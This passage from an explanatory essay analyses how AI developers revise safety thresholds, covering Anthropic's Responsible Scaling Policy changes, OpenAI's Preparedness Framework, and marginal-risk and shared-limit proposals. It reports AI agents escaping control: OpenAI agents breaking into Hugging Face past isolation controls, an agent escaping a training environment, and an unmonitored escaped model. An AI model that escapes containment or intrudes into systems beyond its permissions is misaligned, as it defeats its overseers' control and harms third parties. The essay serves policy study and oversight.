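The idea fits even less well when the developer's own systems are the hazard. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests in July, they were running with reduced safeguards and got past controls meant to isolate them. The break-in didn't require any ability to spread to an outside attacker first. Toner leaves loss of control out of the argument because people have long experience of adapting to new tools in the hands of bad actors, but none of dealing with machines smarter and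 more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do suggest some adaptations to loss of control, such as human approval for important decisions, audits and protection for whistleblowers. These can limit the damage, but they have to be in place before the system runs, and the time open-weight models take to catch up doesn't show how much time there is to prepare.

### Does planning for failure encourage it?

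Critics of adaptation can object that if society prepares for dangerous AI models, developers may feel less pressure to withhold them, and governments may accept risks they would otherwise have prevented. Similarly, people who live behind a levee may feel safe enough to build more houses there, so a flood over the top does more damage.

If preparation cuts the harm from each catastrophe by 40%, expected harm still falls unless catastrophes become at least about 67% more frequent (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). For a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, preparation might cut the harm by only 5%, and an increase in frequency of just over 5% would cancel the benefit. The objection that preparation could make catastrophes more frequent is therefore weak for most cybercrime but strong for the worst outcomes, where reducing harm depends almost entirely on prevention.

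Supporters reply that refusing to prepare doesn't make prevention succeed. Some developers will release models without safeguards whatever others do, and people can often remove the safeguards from open-weight models cheaply. Climate policy offers some reassurance that preparation need not crowd out prevention. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance, which leaves most of the money for mitigation. But that figure doesn't show how much mitigation would have received if nobody had planned to adapt.

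The reply is convincing as long as developers don't count defences that don't exist yet. If a company releases a model because hospitals will be better protected next year, the hospitals face the risk before they have the protection. Toner wrote that anyone who took the essay as a reason to relax had misunderstood it, since using a buffer takes several large, urgent projects for each threat.

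## Who may move a threshold, and in which direction?

If hospitals and software companies become harder to attack, an AI developer has a good reason to raise its capability thresholds. It also has a commercial reason, because higher thresholds mean fewer costly safeguards and fewer delayed releases. A fixed threshold eventually stops matching the danger, but a developer that can change its thresholds at will may raise one the first time it would delay a product.

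Developers mostly warn that thresholds become outdated, while critics worry more that companies will revise them for their own convenience. OpenAI noted in August 2026 that it first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the levels it describes. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund expect today's frameworks to need repeated changes, but fear that other companies will treat Anthropic's latest rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

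### How Anthropic has changed its policy

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The table lists the changes in Anthropic's changelog whose direction is fairly clear.

| Date | What Anthropic did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a prompt for more testing | Looser |
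| March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard must stop | Looser |
| February 2026 | Dropped its implied promise to pause, and promised regular risk reports | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, request outside reviews of risk reports | Stricter |
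| July 2026 | Guaranteed unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance | Looser |

The May 2025 change made that security standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put it into effect. Anthropic said the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but a company trying to avoid the requirement could have given a similar explanation.

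The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons as a commitment, but reduces stronger security against state hackers to a recommendation for the industry.

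Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company acting alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

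Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later accepted it. Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. In 2023 the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any developer on course to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think an honest statement of its limits is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models used only internally.

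Their main concern is that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible warning. Governments will probably notice if a company stops work because it thinks the danger is too great. They are less likely to react to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

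The hardest change to defend is Anthropic's removal of its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Anthropic removed it two weeks after struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it, and also dropped its promise to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from any model that did. The practical loss may have been small, because Anthropic had already published a sabotage report covering some of the same ground. Anthropic also argued that the burdensome consequences of crossing the threshold had given it an incentive not to declare it crossed. But any threshold that matters creates that incentive, so a company could use the same argument to justify removing all of them.

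Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models. A company can evidently pause without having promised to. But nobody outside Anthropic could have relied on it to pause, and a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what other companies will do.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Astra had shown signs of Critical cyber abilities, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework. It promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*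 (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated its abilities.

OpenAI had already revised the framework in April 2025. That version required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, noted that it didn't yet specify those safeguards. OpenAI was still working them out when Astra came close to that level in 2026. Leaving the details until later avoids rules that go out of date, but it works only if the company fills them in before it needs them.

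OpenAI has since published parts of a new approach. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear operators use, as a long-term aim, and it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards at each stage from research to public release. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework.

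OpenAI's current framework leaves the main decisions inside the company. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. It is less clear who does the underlying work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team responsible in July. OpenAI disputes this.

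In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These assessors could make a convenient revision to a threshold harder to justify, but evaluating safeguards does not in itself give them a veto over the thresholds.

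### A shared limit that rises

A company that tightens its rules alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that Jakub Pachocki's proposed limit on loss would apply across the industry, which would avoid this problem. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed broader limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

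The proposed measure is perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss described in an earlier section:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity. Altman and Brockman would set the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do.

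Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would stop careful developers from falling behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and they wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't propose a level for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

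That criticism is too harsh if developers really have to prove their safeguards before each step, because the limit would not move when the proof failed. But tying the limit to human ability could make it rise almost automatically. Suppose AI may be at most twice as capable as people on some scale, and each generation of AI tools makes people 20% more capable. After ten generations, people using the tools would be about six times as capable as before, and the limit would be more than twelve times the original human level. If the limit were instead based on people working without AI, it would stay at twice the original human level. Developers would have to decide which group to use before agreeing on a number.

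### Measuring a model against its rivals

Without a shared limit, a developer can argue that its model adds little risk because competitors already offer something similar. This marginal-risk reasoning relies on the moving baseline described in an earlier section. Alaga and Chen (2025) warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable relative to the level before it, can add up to a total that nobody would have accepted at the start.

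Suppose one kind of AI misuse causes $100 million of expected harm a year, and society would tolerate no more than $1 billion. Five developers each release four models a year. Each developer follows a rule that a release may add no more than 10% to the harm existing models cause, and every release uses the full allowance.

| Releases so far | Time | Expected annual harm | Added by the latest release |
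|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | $100 million | – |
| 10 | 6 months | $259 million | $24 million |
| 20 | 1 year | $673 million | $61 million |
| 25 | 15 months | $1.08 billion | $98 million |
| 40 | 2 years | $4.5 billion | $411 million |

The 25th release takes the total over the limit, although it adds less than a tenth of what society would tolerate. Its developer could fairly ask why it should hold back when the developers of the previous 24 didn't. After two years the harm is 45 times what it was at the start, even though every developer has kept to the rule. A limit on the total would prevent this, but someone would have to divide the remaining allowance among competing companies.

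The usual reply is that one company's restraint may not lower total risk. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

For misuse, the reply can be correct. Suppose criminals make 200 attempts with a model whose safeguards stop 95% of them, so ten succeed. If the developer withdraws the model and 50 of those attempts move to a rival model whose safeguards stop only half, 25 succeed, which is worse than before. But criminals who compare models may already have chosen the rival, in which case withdrawing the model would change little.

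The reply is much weaker for accidents involving a developer's own systems. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one of them stops, it falls to 7.8%. A criminal might use one company's model in place of another's, but with accidents, each company's model adds to the risk. Stopping therefore lowers the total risk unless it makes the remaining companies more reckless or the company that stopped had been making them safer.

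### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of the argument

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve its risk reports. Extra rules apply if the company finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors. It must then explain

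1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
2. how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
3. what benefits it expects from keeping its models available or developing better ones;
4. what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the industry's total. That acknowledgment is a safeguard against the problem in the table, because a reader would see both the $1.08 billion and the $98 million. But Anthropic decides whether the argument played a major role, and it can redact sensitive parts of the public report.

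OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is a weak standard if the rival is very careless, because OpenAI could meet it by being only slightly more careful. If several companies followed the same rule, they could all end up with safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful company.

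Anthropic also has commitments that work in the other direction. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its AI-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary. More generally, if a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

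That leaves out a close race against one careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. The word "every" also makes the condition hard to meet. If five competitors each independently have a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 59%. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

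Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. Now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which Anthropic expects to be common, because it then keeps the safeguards it started with.

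### Rules for revising a threshold

Several kinds of rule could let thresholds change without leaving the decision entirely to the company they restrict. Most have a precedent outside AI.

| Rule | Working precedent | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body decides | The NRC sets the design-basis threat for nuclear plants | The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold |
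| The company publishes its reasons | US agencies explain new regulations and respond to public comments | California's SB 53 and Anthropic's changelog |
| Loosening is harder than tightening | US water pollution permits | Anthropic's aim not to weaken safety goals just because it can't meet them |
| The risk limit stays and the test changes | Dutch flood law | No company has adopted a numerical limit of this kind |

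Having an outside body set the limits removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but that body can still loosen a limit under pressure. The NRC raised the permitted temperature of the cooling water at the Turkey Point nuclear plant, and industry objections about cost may have influenced its list of the weapons that plants must be able to defend against. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

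Publishing reasons is the easiest of these rules to adopt, and it already works in AI. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic publishes each new version of its framework by the day it takes effect. The table of changes earlier in this section relies on these explanations, but developers publish them only once the decision is final. The EU's code of practice adds some pressure to tighten. Signatories to the code commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, as a template by METR (2025) notes, so a company may have to improve its rules when others do.

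A rule that makes thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen would deal more directly with companies relaxing them under pressure. Since 1987, the US Clean Water Act has generally prevented regulators from renewing a factory's pollution permit with weaker limits, with exceptions such as when new information justifies a change. (The NRC's backfit rule has the opposite bias, since it makes new requirements harder to impose.) An absolute ban on loosening would go too far. If a company reviewed a threshold ten times with random errors and always kept the strictest estimate, the threshold would end up about 1.5 standard errors too strict on average. Companies might also set lenient thresholds initially if they knew they could never relax them.

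A delay would avoid most of these problems. A developer could tighten a threshold immediately but would have to wait 90 days to loosen one, giving others time to criticize its reasons. Anthropic's May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders would then have taken effect in August, and the original standard would have applied until then. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, so it couldn't have loosened the Critical threshold before the release. A company could adopt such a rule without waiting for a regulator, though it would also need to promise to give the same notice before repealing the delay.

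Keeping the risk limit fixed while changing the capability test is the most principled option, and Dutch engineers already do something similar when they revise water levels without touching the legal flood probability. With the formula from the first section, if L is the most harm a model may add in a year, the largest increase it may cause in an attack's chance of success is

P = L/(N × h)

The threshold can move in either direction, but only when the evidence about attackers or defences changes. Suppose L, the limit on the extra losses a model may cause in a year, is $100 million, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs $1 million. The model may add up to ten percentage points to the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the number of attempts doubles, the threshold falls to five points. If better backups then cut the cost of each success to $250,000, the threshold rises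 to 20 points.

A developer could still get the threshold it wanted by choosing convenient values for N and h. Governments, which know more about attackers, could supply those two figures and leave the developer to measure what its model adds.
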